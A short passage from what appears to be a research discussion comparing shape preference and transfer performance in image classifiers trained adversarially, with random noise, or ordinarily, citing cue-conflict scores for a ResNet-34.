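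Most of the evidence on shape preference comes from comparing adversarial with ordinary training, as Chen and colleagues did. *The Shape of Events* also tests a network trained with random noise, whose cue-conflict score was 26%, compared with 21% for the ordinary network and 57% for the adversarially trained one. None of the paper's nine training methods was an explicit penalty on sensitivity. Even if one had been, a gap in shape preference between networks of unequal robustness could not show whether the two methods differ at equal strength. The adversarially trained network, a ResNet-34, had the highest shape score of the nine but transferred worse than the ordinary network on most tasks, so a penalised network's shape score would be a poor predictor of how well it transfers, and vice versa.
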